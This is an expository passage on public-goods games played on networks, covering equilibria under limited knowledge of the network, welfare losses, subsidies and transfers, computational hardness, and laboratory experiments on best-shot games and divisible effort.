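The expected payoffs in the table never fall as degree rises. Galeotti and colleagues prove this for any game of this kind with positive externalities. A player can always copy the choice of someone with one neighbour fewer, and the extra neighbour then does no harm and may help. When players know the whole network, by contrast, the hub of a star earns less than the leaves if it is the only contributor.

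In the example, 72 percent of the population contribute, but only half of people's neighbours do. Anyone who judges the population by their neighbours therefore overestimates free riding, as Jackson points out for strategic substitutes in general. If neighbours were a fair sample of the same population, p would be higher at any given cut-off. Players with two links would then contribute only 30 percent of the time, and the share of contributors would fall from 72 to 55 percent.

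### When an idle neighbour does harm

The cut-off rule assumes that a neighbour who does nothing is harmless. That may be wrong for vaccination, where an unvaccinated neighbour can infect others. *Externalities Aggregation in Network Games* (Feri and Pin, 2020) considers a game in which vaccinated players are safe, and unvaccinated players are safe only if all their neighbours are vaccinated. Actions are still strategic substitutes, since a player has less reason to get vaccinated when more neighbours do. But an unvaccinated player with d neighbours is safe with probability p^d, where p is the probability that a neighbour is vaccinated. This falls as d rises, so the best-connected people have the most reason to get vaccinated.

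With the same costs and beliefs as in the table, everyone with two or more links now gets vaccinated, and people with one link do so with probability 0.2. This makes p equal to 0.8, which leaves people with one link indifferent between getting vaccinated and not. A survey showing that well-connected people contribute more is therefore not enough to tell whether contributions are substitutes or complements.

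Feri and Pin also consider free riders whose payoff depends on the *average* of their neighbours' choices. Having more neighbours makes this average less variable without changing its expected value. Contributions therefore fall with degree if the free riders' payoff is a strictly concave function of the average, and rise with degree if it is strictly convex.

### Saturation numbers above 1

Players who know only their degree have to average over the different numbers of neighbours who might contribute. The sizes of the marginal gains therefore matter as well as k, which is all that players need to know about value and cost when everyone knows the network.

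With g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m), the expected marginal gain from contributing is 5(1 − p/2)^d for a player with d links whose neighbours each contribute with probability p. If the cost is 1, k is 3. If a neighbour is again equally likely to have one, two, three or four links, players with up to three links contribute in equilibrium, so p is 0.75. The expected marginal gain is then 1.22 for a player with three links, which is above the cost, and 0.76 for a player with four, which is below it.

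If each of the first three contributions is instead worth 1.25 and further ones are worth nothing, a player with three links gains nothing from contributing when all three neighbours contribute, compared with 0.625 before. The cost is still 1 and k is still 3. If everyone with up to three links contributed, the expected marginal gain at three links would be 0.72, which is less than the cost. In equilibrium, players with three links contribute with probability 0.34, instead of always.

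Players with fewer than k neighbours always contribute, as they do under full knowledge, so those with one or two links contribute in both games. The cut-off is never below k.

### Why so few equilibria remain

Many of the equilibria under full knowledge require players to know their exact positions. On a ring of six, the best-shot game has five pure equilibria, and in two of them every second player contributes. Players who know only that they have two neighbours cannot tell whether they should contribute or free-ride. In the symmetric equilibrium, they all contribute with the same probability, which is 0.55 at a cost of 0.2. Sometimes two neighbours both contribute, and sometimes a player and both neighbours all free-ride. Neither can happen in a pure equilibrium under full knowledge.

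Limited knowledge can also rule out equilibria in which players with the same degree act alike, such as the one on a star where only the hub contributes. If players know only their own degree, and that degree does not affect their beliefs about their neighbours, a leaf always has more reason to contribute than the hub.

Two equilibria also cannot have different cut-offs. If they did, neighbours would be more likely to contribute in the equilibrium with the higher cut-off, so everyone would have less reason to contribute in it. But players with degrees between the two cut-offs would contribute in that equilibrium and free-ride in the other, which is a contradiction.

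Jackson and Zenou describe a version in which players also differ in cost, so almost nobody is indifferent. Each p that players might expect implies a share of neighbours who would contribute. With strategic substitutes, this share falls as the expected p rises, so the two can be equal at only one value. If costs in the best-shot example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this value is about 0.36. The share of players who contribute then declines gradually with the number of links instead of dropping at a sharp cut-off, from 64 percent of players with one link to 40 percent with two, 26 percent with three and 16 percent with four.

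### What a better-connected network does

Suppose everyone in the best-shot example expects neighbours to have one more link than before, so that two, three, four and five links are equally likely. At a cost of 0.2, the cut-off rises from two links to three. Players with two links still contribute, and those with three, who used to free-ride, now contribute with probability 0.66. But the probability p that a neighbour contributes falls from 0.5 to 0.42, because fewer neighbours have three links or fewer.

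Galeotti and colleagues prove that both effects hold generally. When players expect their neighbours to be better connected, the cut-off never falls, and players at the new cut-off expect each neighbour to contribute with a probability no higher than before. If the cut-off fell, neighbours would contribute less, both because they had higher degrees and because the cut-off was lower, so players who had just stopped contributing would have a reason to start again.

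In the example, players with any given number of links are no better off than before. For instance, the probability that a player with four links has a contributing neighbour falls from 0.94 to 0.88. The average payoff still rises slightly, from 0.829 to 0.837, because more people have many links. The share of players who contribute falls from 72 to 56 percent.

These results concern the degrees of neighbours, and adding links to a network does not always raise those degrees. Galeotti and colleagues describe a population in which half the people have two links and half have ten, so five out of six neighbours have ten links. If the people with two links had eight instead, only five out of nine neighbours would have ten.

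The equilibrium depends on how many neighbours have degrees on each side of the cut-off. In the first best-shot example, neighbours with four links would still free-ride if they had 40, so nobody else would change their choice. Making the distribution of links more unequal can therefore raise contributions, lower them or have no effect, even if the average stays the same.

### When neighbours' degrees are correlated

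People with many links may tend to know others with many links, or others with few. Galeotti and colleagues cite evidence that the first pattern is common among scientific co-authors and film actors, and the second among internet routers and web pages.

If well-connected players tend to have poorly connected neighbours, they have a further reason to free-ride, because such neighbours are more likely to contribute. Galeotti and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one symmetric equilibrium in which contributions never rise with degree. There may be other symmetric equilibria in which contributions do rise with degree. For example, if everybody knows that the network is a star, a player's degree reveals their position, and the hub can again be the only contributor.

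If well-connected players tend to know each other, the cut-off rule can fail. Suppose some people form lines of three, like Ada, Ben and Cleo, and everyone else has three neighbours who also have three neighbours each. In one equilibrium of the best-shot game with a cost of 0.2, the people at the ends of the lines contribute, those in the middle free-ride, and people with three neighbours contribute with probability 0.42. The probability of contributing thus falls from 1 with one neighbour to 0 with two, then rises again with three. More links no longer guarantee a higher payoff either, since people in the middle of a line get 1 and people with three neighbours get an expected 0.8. In a second equilibrium, the middle person in each line contributes and the ends free-ride.

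In a small group, correlation is hard to avoid. Ruiz-Palazuelos (2022) assumes in *Network Perception in Network Games* that players know how many people there are and exactly how many have each degree. If Ada, Ben and Cleo know that two of them have one link and one has two, they can work out that they form a line, and both of its best-shot equilibria are possible again. If the cost is above 0.5, there are also two equilibria that full knowledge of the network would rule out. In one of them, Ada is the only contributor. Cleo knows that she has one neighbour but not whether it is Ada or Ben, and she would rather take an even chance of having access to Ada's contribution than contribute herself. Her neighbour is Ben, so she has no access to a contribution.

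In another of Ruiz-Palazuelos's examples, one of five people has one link, three have two and one has three. The network could be a ring of four with one person attached, or a triangle with a tail of two people, and the players consider these equally likely. At a cost between 1/6 and 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which the people with one and three links contribute and the three with two links free-ride. Above 1/2, the person with three links can be the only contributor, and above 5/6, so can the person with one link. The cut-off rule fails because players learn something about their neighbours from their own number of links. For instance, the person with three links knows that no neighbour has three.

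Galeotti and colleagues find a similar result in large networks when players also know how many links each of their neighbours has. There is still an equilibrium in which having more neighbours, or neighbours with fewer links, never makes a player more likely to contribute. But there can also be other equilibria, some of which don't follow this pattern.

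## How far equilibria fall short, and what can improve them

Suppose a star has five leaves, the value function is g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m), and contributing costs 2, so the saturation number k is 2. As on other stars with k = 2, the only equilibrium is for the leaves to contribute and the hub to free-ride. The table compares this equilibrium with two other outcomes.

| Contributors | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Total |
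|---|---|---|---|
| The five leaves (equilibrium) | 9.69 | 3 | 24.69 |
| The hub alone | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| Everyone | 7.84 | 5.5 | 35.34 |

Total welfare, the sum of all payoffs, is about 24.7 in equilibrium. It would be about 35.3, the highest possible total, if the hub contributed too. Even if only the hub contributed, welfare would be higher than in equilibrium, with one contribution instead of five.

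The hub's contribution would add only 0.16 to its own value, because five contributions already reach it, but it would add 2.5 to the value of each leaf. In general, a contribution by player i raises total welfare if

Δg(n_i) + Σ Δg(x_j + n_j) > c

where the sum runs over i's neighbours j. Player i considers only the first term. On this star, each additional leaf halves that term for the hub and adds 2.5 to the sum, so the more the hub's contribution is worth to others, the less reason the hub has to make it. The conflict is this sharp because the leaves have no other neighbours. If plenty of other contributions reached them, they would gain little from the hub's.

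The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium. It is 1.43 here and approaches 1.83 as the number of leaves grows. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) derives an exact formula for a game where efforts are strategic complements. People do too little in that game as well, but not because others have already done enough. If everyone has the same cost and effects between players are symmetric, the worst ratio for a given network is (1 − ρ)²/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects between players. The ratio is 1.8 when ρ is 0.4 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.5.

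### A bad equilibrium, or no good one

The star above has only one equilibrium, so better coordination cannot help. In the best-shot game on the same star, welfare falls short only when players end up in a worse equilibrium. Suppose access to a contribution is worth 1, further contributions add nothing and the cost c of contributing is below 1. In one equilibrium, only the hub contributes and total welfare is 6 − c, the highest possible. In another, only the leaves contribute and total welfare is 6 − 5c. At a cost of 0.8, the totals are 5.2 and 2.

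Someone could move the players from the bad equilibrium to the good one by persuading the hub to contribute for a while. Once the leaves stopped contributing in response, the hub would want to continue without further persuasion. On the first star, the hub would go back to free riding as soon as the persuasion ended.

A network can have both problems, as in the earlier best-shot example of two linked hubs with three leaves each. If both hubs contributed, the total payoff would be 8 − 2c, but the best equilibrium gives 8 − 4c and the worst gives 8 − 6c. Coordinating on the best equilibrium can therefore recover half of the worst equilibrium's shortfall.

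*Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012) notes that when effort is divisible, no equilibrium in Bramoullé and Kranton's model reaches the highest welfare. In equilibrium, each contributor chooses the effort at which a little more would be worth exactly its cost to them, so that extra effort would benefit the neighbours at no net cost to the contributor.

### Which equilibrium is best

Many networks have both specialised equilibria, where each player gives the full amount e* or nothing, and equilibria where some players share the effort. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, ask when a specialised equilibrium has the highest welfare. Their answer depends on how much value still rises beyond e*, which they measure by

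σ = [b(ne*) − b(e*)] / [c·e*·(n − 1)]

The parameter σ is the average slope of the value function b between e* and ne*, divided by the unit cost of effort, c. It lies between 0 and 1. If b(e*) and the slope of b at e* stay the same, changing σ does not change the equilibria, but it can change which of them is best.

When σ is close to 1, effort beyond e* is worth almost c per unit to everyone it reaches. A unit of effort by someone with d neighbours then costs c and gives a benefit of about c to that person and to each neighbour, for a net gain of about cd. Welfare is therefore highest when the contributors have as many links in total as possible. Pandit and Kulkarni prove that on any network, the specialised equilibrium whose contributors have the highest total degree comes arbitrarily close to the highest equilibrium welfare as σ approaches 1.

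When σ is close to 0, effort beyond e* adds almost no value, so the best equilibrium is the one with the least total effort. On a network without loops, this is a specialised equilibrium whose contributors form the smallest maximal independent set. On a network with loops, sharing the effort can require less of it in total. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the equilibrium in which everyone contributes equally has the lowest total effort of any equilibrium.

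On the ring of five, with b(y) = 2√y and c = 1, total welfare is about 8.33 if everyone gives a third and 8.83 in a specialised equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, one player gives 1 and the two players furthest away give a half each, for a total of 8.90. If value stopped rising at e*, equal sharing would be the best equilibrium, because it takes only 5/3 units of effort instead of 2. These differences are small compared with the gap to the optimum, where everyone gives 3 units and total welfare is 15.

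For one class of networks, Pandit and Kulkarni find that only specialised equilibria reach the highest equilibrium welfare, whatever the value of σ. These networks have no loops, and each person either has a single neighbour or is linked to exactly one person who does. A line of four people is an example. Every equilibrium on such a network has the same total effort, half of n·e*.

### How hard it is to find the best outcome

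With concave value, players reach some equilibrium by taking turns improving their own payoffs, but finding a particular kind of equilibrium can be much harder. Deciding whether a best-shot game has an equilibrium with at least r contributors is NP-complete because large independent sets are hard to find, as Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik point out in *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification*.

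If saturation numbers differ, it can even be hard to tell whether a particular person contributes in any equilibrium. Suppose Ben's only neighbour is Ada, who is also linked to everyone in a large network. Everybody has a saturation number of 1 except Ada, whose number is s + 1. Ben contributes only if Ada free-rides, which she does only if at least s of her other neighbours also contribute. Those neighbours must form an independent set. Ben therefore contributes in some equilibrium if and only if the large network has an independent set of at least s people.

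A planner who could assign contributions would also face a hard problem. Yang and Wang prove that it is NP-hard to find the outcome with the highest total welfare, or the one in which the worst-off player does best. Their proofs use value functions that can fall as contributions rise, but maximizing total welfare is also NP-hard with concave value. In the best-shot game with a cost below 1, total welfare is highest when as few players as possible contribute while everyone either contributes or has a neighbor who does. Finding such a set of contributors, called a minimum dominating set, is NP-hard. Yang and Wang's fast methods for tree-like networks work for both welfare problems.

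### When everyone can gain

On the star with k = 2, total welfare would be higher if the hub contributed, but the hub would lose about 1.84. No other outcome is as good for the hub as the equilibrium, where it has access to five contributions without contributing. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, although total welfare is 30 percent below its maximum. To make up the hub's loss, the leaves would have to pay it money, because they already contribute all they can.

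If effort is divisible, people may be able to compensate each other with effort. Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, give a test for when this is possible. They start from a situation in which nobody would gain by doing more alone. For each pair of people, they ask how much extra effort person i would make in return for one more unit from person j. These rates form the benefits matrix, B. Everyone can gain from a suitable joint increase in effort if the largest eigenvalue of B is above 1.

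Suppose Ada would work half an hour for an extra hour of Ben's work, while Ben would work three hours for an extra hour of Ada's. The largest eigenvalue is √(0.5 × 3), or about 1.22. If Ada works one hour and Ben two and a half, Ada receives something worth an hour and a quarter of her work, and Ben something worth three hours of his. Both gain. If Ben would work only an hour and a half for an hour of Ada's work, the eigenvalue would be 0.87, and no exchange could benefit both. (The rates hold only for small changes, so for larger ones the calculation has to be repeated along the way.)

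In a larger group, people can also return favours indirectly. One person's extra effort benefits a second, who does more for a third, who does more for the first. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue gives the proportions in which everyone should raise their effort so that each person's gain exceeds their cost. As efforts rise, further effort is usually worth less, and the eigenvalue falls. Elliott and Golub prove that an outcome in which everybody makes some effort is Pareto efficient exactly when the eigenvalue equals 1. If it is below 1, everyone would gain by doing less.

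The test also identifies people without whom no agreement is possible. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo do not benefit from each other's work, but each would work half an hour in exchange for an hour of Dan's, and he would work three hours in exchange for an hour of any of theirs. Dan can still trade work with Ben and Cleo if Ada leaves, but if he leaves, the other three have nothing to trade and the eigenvalue is zero. This is so even though an hour of his work is worth much less to them than an hour of theirs is to him.

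Elliott and Golub connect efficient outcomes to eigenvector centrality, a measure of importance in which a person's score is proportional to the weighted sum of the scores of the people they are linked to. Each efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, with people's centralities in B as the weights. A person has a high weight if they can do a lot for others with high weights.

The second connection concerns Lindahl outcomes, named after an economist who proposed charging each person a personal price for a public good. Here, each person pays such a price for every unit of another's effort and is paid for their own. In a Lindahl outcome, everyone stays within budget and, at the prices they face, wants exactly the efforts that people make. Elliott and Golub prove that efforts a, if not all zero, form a Lindahl outcome exactly when a = B(a)·a. Each person's effort then equals the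 sum of the others' efforts, weighted by how much that person values them, so efforts are centralities too, with the links counted in the opposite direction. In a Lindahl outcome, no subgroup could do better by making its own agreement if everyone outside it then stopped contributing.

These outcomes can reverse the roles that saturation produces. Suppose each person's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of their neighbours' efforts, minus their own effort. In the Lindahl outcome, everyone's effort equals their degree. On the star with five leaves, the hub gives 5 and each leaf gives 1, because the hub benefits from five people's effort and must reciprocate.

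Nobody would keep such an agreement voluntarily, since each person would gain by contributing less while the others kept their promises. It therefore needs enforcement, or repeated dealings in which people can withdraw favours from those who break it.

### Subsidies

Paying people to contribute lowers their cost and so may raise their saturation number, but their neighbours may contribute less in response. Suppose Ada and Ben are the only players in a best-shot game, where access to a contribution is worth 1 and contributing costs 0.4. Initially, Ben contributes and Ada free-rides. If the government offers Ada 0.5 to contribute, she does so regardless of what Ben does, and Ben stops. There is still only one contribution. The government has spent 0.5, of which Ada keeps 0.1 after paying her cost, and Ben has saved 0.4. Paying both of them would produce a second contribution, but it would be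 worth nothing to anyone.

On the star with k = 2, paying only the hub a subsidy of 1.9 to contribute raises total welfare to its maximum of 35.3. The subsidy reduces the hub's cost of contributing to 0.1, which is less than the 0.16 it gains. The leaves continue to contribute because a second contribution is worth 2.5 to each of them and costs 2. The subsidy itself is a transfer, so it does not change total welfare. Offering 1.9 to every contributor would produce the same outcome at six times the expense.

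If contributing costs 3 instead, k is 1, and total welfare is 27 in the equilibrium where only the hub contributes and about 19.7 in the one where only the leaves do. Suppose the hub is contributing and the government pays one leaf 0.6 to contribute. That leaf's contribution makes the hub stop, and the other four leaves then start. The number of contributors rises from one to five, but welfare falls by more than a quarter. In the other equilibrium, a subsidy to the hub would make all the leaves stop contributing and raise welfare by 7.3. So the withdrawal of neighbours is not always a reason against a subsidy, and the number of contributors is a poor measure of its success.

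Somebody also has to pay for the subsidy. On the star with k = 2, each leaf would gain 2.5 from the hub's contribution, and a subsidy of just over 1.84 is enough to get the hub to contribute. Any one leaf would therefore gain by paying the whole subsidy, but it would gain more if another leaf paid. The subsidy is thus a public good for the leaves, and they have the same reason to free-ride on it as on any other.

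A government could tax the leaves, but this may not work if people can opt out. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) studies taxes and subsidies for security investments that also protect other people. It proves that, for general networks and preferences, no such scheme can guarantee the social optimum, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit all at once. A person who stays out avoids the tax and still benefits from other people's contributions. All three are possible in some cases, for instance when people can agree to raise their investments together or pay the most influential among them to do more.

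Angulo (2026), in *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?*, finds a similar limit in a different game. Radio operators share a fixed running cost, and everyone benefits in proportion to the size of the largest group of connected active relays. Each operator will pay at most the value they would lose by switching off. In a ring of eight, switching off one relay disconnects only that relay, so the group can raise at most 8 units. In a line of eight, switching off a relay near the middle splits the group roughly in half, so the group can raise up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 20. Angulo proves that with five or more relays, no connected network can raise more than a line. But if the eight operators are the whole population, the service is worth 64 to them in total. As the population grows, the share of the total benefit that even a line can raise falls towards one quarter.

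### Income transfers

In the yes-or-no game, payoffs do not depend on income, so moving money between players does not change their choices. Such transfers can matter in Allouch's model, in which people give to a local public good out of their income.

When everyone is linked to everyone, a small transfer between givers has no effect because each changes their gift by exactly the amount of the transfer, as in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model. Economists call this neutrality.

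On other networks, somebody may have access to Ada's gifts but not Ben's. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan form the earlier ring of four, in that order. Each has $90 and wants 60 percent of their income, counting their neighbours' gifts, to go to the public good, so each gives $30. If Ada hands Ben $10, her gift falls to $12 and his rises to $48. Cleo, who is linked to Ben but not Ada, cuts hers to $18, and Dan, who is linked to Ada but not Ben, raises his to $42. Total gifts are still $120, but Ada is better off, even though she paid, because both her neighbours give more than before. Ben received the money but is worse off because both his neighbours give less.

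Allouch proves that if everyone divides an extra dollar in the same way, transfers leave total giving unchanged only on networks where everybody has the same number of neighbours. In *A network approach to welfare*, Allouch and King (2019) work out which transfers affect people's consumption. For each person, they add up the money gained or lost by that person and all their neighbours. Two small transfers have the same effect on everyone's consumption exactly when each person's sum is the same under both. On a line of five people, for example, moving a dollar from the first person to the second has the same effect as moving one from the fifth to the fourth, because in both cases the sum is 1 for the person in the middle and 0 for everyone else.

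If all the sums are zero, the transfer has no effect. This happens when money moves between two linked people who have the same other neighbours. On the line of five, taking a dollar each from the first and fourth people and giving one each to the second and fifth also changes nobody's consumption.

A government can sometimes raise money without changing anyone's consumption. In an example from Allouch and King, two linked people each have two further friends with no other links. The government takes a dollar from each of the four friends and gives a dollar to each of the two people in the centre. The friends each give a dollar less to the public good, and the two in the centre each give a dollar more. Everyone has access to as much of the good as before, but total gifts have fallen by $2 because a dollar given in the centre reaches more people. The government has $2 left over, which it can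 distribute so that everyone gains.

This does not work on every network. Allouch and King prove that on a star, or on a network where everyone has the same degree, no small transfer can make anyone better off without harming somebody else if people spend fixed shares of their income, as on the ring above. But transfers on a star can still raise total welfare. Allouch (2017), in *The cost of segregation in (social) networks*, shows that a transfer's effect on total welfare depends on the same scores that Bervoets and Makihara use for changes in a player's needs, except that the weight on each neighbour's score is a, the share of an extra dollar that goes to private consumption. Moving money from a person with a high score to one with a low score always raises total welfare.

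Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo form a line with Ben in the middle, and again have $90 each and spend 60 percent on the good. Ben's score is 0.29, and the other two have scores of 0.88. If Ada and Cleo each hand Ben $3, he raises his gift by $7.41, more than the $6 he received, because they cut their own gifts by $4.76 each. If neighbours' gifts count as income, Ada and Cleo each end up $4.41 richer, while Ben ends up $3.53 poorer despite receiving the money. The sum of their three incomes, counted this way, rises by $5.29.

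Such gains may be small or zero. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, all the scores are equal and no transfer changes total welfare. Allouch also shows that in certain networks of segregated groups, whose members have more links within their group than outside it, the average gain per dollar transferred shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

### Concern for others

The hub would contribute without any payment if it cared enough about the leaves. Li, Deng and colleagues (2023) compare three kinds of concern in *Altruism, Collectivism and Egalitarianism*. An altruist adds to their own payoff a fraction *a* of the value each neighbour they care about gets from the good. A collectivist counts every neighbour's value in full. An egalitarian adds a fraction *a* of the lowest value any neighbour they care about gets.

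On the star with k = 2, contributing leaves the hub 1.84 worse off and gives each of the five leaves 2.5. An altruistic hub counts the gains of all five leaves, so it contributes if a × 12.5 is more than 1.84, which requires a to be above about 0.15. An egalitarian hub counts only one leaf's gain, however many leaves there are, so it contributes if a × 2.5 is more than 1.84, which requires a to be above about 0.74. Modest altruism is enough here because the hub has many neighbours.

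A player's contribution affects only their own value, their neighbours' values and their own cost, and a collectivist counts all of these in full. When a collectivist changes their contribution, their payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as total welfare. This makes total welfare a potential function under collectivism, so a pure equilibrium always exists, whatever the shape of the value functions, and the outcome with the highest total welfare is a pure equilibrium.

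Bad equilibria can survive even when everybody is a collectivist. In the best-shot game on the star, suppose all the leaves contribute and the hub does not. The hub does not start, because everyone already has access to a contribution and another would only add a cost. No leaf stops, because it would lose the only contribution it has access to. Total welfare stays at 6 − 5c, instead of the 6 − c it would reach if only the hub contributed. Collectivists count the benefit to their neighbours, but several of them may still need to change together to raise welfare.

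Li and colleagues also consider a planner who uses campaigns to change who cares about whom, at a cost for each connection, to get everyone to contribute or to maximize total welfare. This problem can be solved quickly for collectivists but is NP-hard for altruists, even on trees and in fully linked groups. The star gives some intuition for this. If a is 0.5, each leaf the hub cares about adds 1.25 to its reason to contribute, so any two leaves are enough. But if leaves differ in how much they gain and in how much it costs to make the hub care about them, the planner has to find the cheapest combination with a large enough total gain. This is a version of the knapsack problem, a hard problem of choosing among items with different sizes and prices.

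For egalitarians, the problem is easy if one player can care about another without being cared about in return. If concern must be mutual, the problem is easy on trees but NP-hard on networks where everyone is linked to everyone else, and on networks in general. These results cover value functions of any shape, so some of the hard cases may be easier when value is concave.

### Adding and removing links

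Kempe and colleagues let a planner with a budget add or remove links in the network, each at a given price. They consider four goals, each of which requires the new network to have a certain kind of equilibrium.

| Goal | Difficulty with concave value |
|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | quick to solve |
| Exactly the people in a given group contribute | quick to solve |
| At least the people in a given group contribute | NP-hard |
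| At least r people contribute | NP-hard |

The table is the same for convex and S-shaped value. If value functions can have any shape, all four goals are hard.

With concave value, everyone contributes exactly when each player has fewer neighbours than their saturation number, so the planner reaches the first goal only by removing links. If k is 2 for everyone, each person can keep at most one link, so the remaining links must form separate pairs. The planner should keep the set of pairs whose links would cost the most in total to remove, which computer scientists have long been able to find quickly with matching algorithms. Kempe and colleagues extend this method to other saturation numbers, and to value functions for which the planner may need to add some links and remove others.

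The second goal splits into two separate tasks. Each person outside the chosen group needs enough neighbours in it to prefer free riding, so the planner adds the cheapest missing links from that person to the group. These links do not affect the contributors, who gain nothing from a link to a free rider. Within the group, the planner removes links as before.

For the last two goals, the planner does not know in advance who else will contribute. These goals are hard even if no links can change, because the planner must still find out whether the existing network has the right kind of equilibrium.

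None of the four goals is to raise welfare, and pursuing them can lower it. On the star with k = 2, the planner can make everyone contribute by removing four of the hub's five links. The hub then contributes only because it has lost access to most of the contributions it used to benefit from. The hub and its one remaining neighbour get 5.5 each, and the four people left alone get 3 each, so the total falls from 24.7 to 23.

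Adding links can do much better, even if the hub never contributes. Suppose the planner links four of the five leaves in two pairs. All five leaves still contribute, since none has more than one contributing neighbour. The paired leaves now each have access to two contributions instead of one, which raises total welfare to about 34.7, almost as much as if the hub had contributed on the original star.

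In practice, a planner may not be able to add links one at a time. Kempe and colleagues assume that each link has its own cost, but they note that a community meeting creates many links for a single cost. The methods for a chosen group also guarantee only that the desired equilibrium exists. If the new network has other equilibria, the players may settle on one of them instead.

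## What people do in experiments

A game on a network often has several equilibria, and experiments can show whether people reach one, and which. To test saturation, an experiment needs payoffs under which a selfish person contributes when few neighbours do and stops when enough do. Many public-goods experiments instead use linear returns, under which a selfish person gives nothing whatever the others do, so any giving must have a cause other than selfishness. Researchers have run both kinds of game on networks and found very different results.

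### Five people and one useful contribution

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) tested the best-shot game on five-person networks in *Experimental Games on Networks*. In their first experiment, at the University of Innsbruck, half of the 240 participants played the best-shot game and the other half played a game of strategic complements on the same networks. In the best-shot game, participants received 100 points if they or a neighbour contributed, and contributing cost 50. The saturation number k is 1, because a second contribution by the participant or a neighbour adds no further points.

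The experiment used three networks. In the first, players A to E are linked in a line. The second adds a link between B and D, which makes a triangle of B, C and D. The third branches at B, which is linked to A, C and D, and D is also linked to E.

Forty participants saw the whole network and their own position in it. They played five practice rounds, then 40 real ones. In every round, the computer drew new groups of five from fixed pools of ten people and assigned new networks and positions. The table shows the percentage of the time that the player in each position contributed, with the number of neighbours in brackets.

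| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 91 (1) | 15 (2) | 67 (2) | 17 (2) | 94 (1) |
| Triangle | 95 (1) | 9 (3) | 68 (2) | 11 (3) | 91 (1) |
| Branch | 93 (1) | 5 (3) | 94 (1) | 18 (2) | 92 (1) |

On all three networks, it is an equilibrium for A, C and E to contribute while B and D free-ride. Of individual choices, 88 percent fitted this equilibrium. All five members of a group followed it 37 percent of the time in the first 20 rounds and 68 percent of the time in the last 20. C was the slowest to settle. On the line, C contributed 53 percent of the time in the first half and 81 percent in the second.

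### Why groups chose the safer equilibrium

Each network also has equilibria with only two contributors, such as B and E. These give a total payoff of 400 points, the highest possible. With three contributors the total is 350, so the groups gave up an eighth of what they could have earned.

Charness and colleagues explain this choice by what happens after a mistake. Suppose A, C and E are the contributors on the line and one of them fails to contribute. Only that person loses access to the good, because B and D each still have a contributing neighbour. If B and E are the contributors and B fails, then A, B and C all lose access, and any of them may start contributing. This fits Boncinelli and Pin's result that the equilibria with the most contributors survive in the long run if only contributors make mistakes.

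That result is probably not the whole explanation. It concerns the very long run, while participants played close to equilibrium even in early rounds. On the branched network, it also applies to the equilibrium in which A, C and D contribute, but there was no support for that equilibrium. Charness and colleagues also found that risk aversion had almost no effect, whereas one might expect more cautious people to contribute more if they were choosing safety.

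A simple habit may have helped, in which people with few neighbours contribute and people with many wait. On the branched network, A, C and E are the only players with one neighbour. But the habit cannot explain behaviour on the line, where B, C and D all have two neighbours, yet C contributed more than four times as often as B. C must have expected, or learned, that B and D would free-ride on the people at the ends.

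The players' interests also conflict. A free rider with a contributing neighbour earns 100 and a contributor earns 50, so players in different positions prefer different equilibria. They did not have this conflict in the game of complements, where an active player earned 33.33 points for each active neighbour and an inactive player always earned 50. On the triangle network, that game has one equilibrium in which nobody is active and another in which B, C and D are. Nobody is worse off in the second, and B, C and D were active 74 percent of the time. B was active in 9 percent of cases in the public-goods game and 75 percent in the game of complements, despite having the same network position in both, so participants were responding to the payoffs.

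The experiment produced few independent observations because the 40 participants formed only four pools, whose members kept meeting each other and could learn a convention together. But all four pools favoured the same equilibrium.

### Knowing only the number of one's neighbours

The other 80 participants in the best-shot game knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. The triangle network had a probability of 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half, and the other two networks split the remaining probability equally. In both cases, the theory of degree cut-offs gives a single pure equilibrium in which players with the same number of neighbours act alike.

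The two equilibria differ only in what players with two neighbours do. If only people with one neighbour contribute, a player with two has no contributing neighbour with probability 1/3 when the triangle network is unlikely and 3/4 when it is likely. Since contributing costs half of what access is worth, it pays only if this probability is above 1/2. Players with two neighbours should therefore free-ride in the first case and contribute in the second. (In the second case, contributing still pays when others with two neighbours do the same, because the probability is then 2/3.)

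| Neighbours | Triangle unlikely: prediction | Share who contributed | Triangle likely: prediction | Share who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contribute | 95% | contribute | 93% |
| 2 | free-ride | 28% | contribute | 60% |
| 3 | free-ride | 1% | free-ride | 10% |

The rise from 28 to 60 percent is the most informative result, because habit alone would not produce it. These players had two neighbours in both cases, and the only difference was what they could expect of those neighbours.

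Overall, 88 percent of choices fitted the equilibrium when the triangle network was unlikely and 84 percent when it was likely. In the last ten rounds, the figure was 91 percent in both cases. Players with two neighbours made the most mistakes, and Charness and colleagues point out that these players also had less to lose. If everyone else follows the equilibrium, a player with two neighbours loses about 17 points on average by making the wrong choice, compared with 50 for a player with three.

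### When people can divide their effort

*Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2008) tested Bramoullé and Kranton's game with 148 students at Utrecht University. Groups of four stayed together for 80 rounds, playing 20 on each of four networks: a fully linked group, a ring, a star, and a triangle with a fourth person linked to one of its members. In each round, everyone chose an investment between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and then saw everybody's investments and payoffs. The value each person received was a logarithmic function of their own and their neighbors' investments, and the saturation level e* was 1.

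The table gives average investments after the first five rounds on each network. The last column adds up these averages for each player and their neighbours.

| Position | Own investment | Total within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fully linked group | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| Ring | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| Star: hub | 0.34 | 2.02 |
| Star: leaf | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Triangle: member linked to the fourth person | 0.33 | 1.57 |
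| Triangle: other two members | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Triangle: fourth person | 0.56 | 0.89 |

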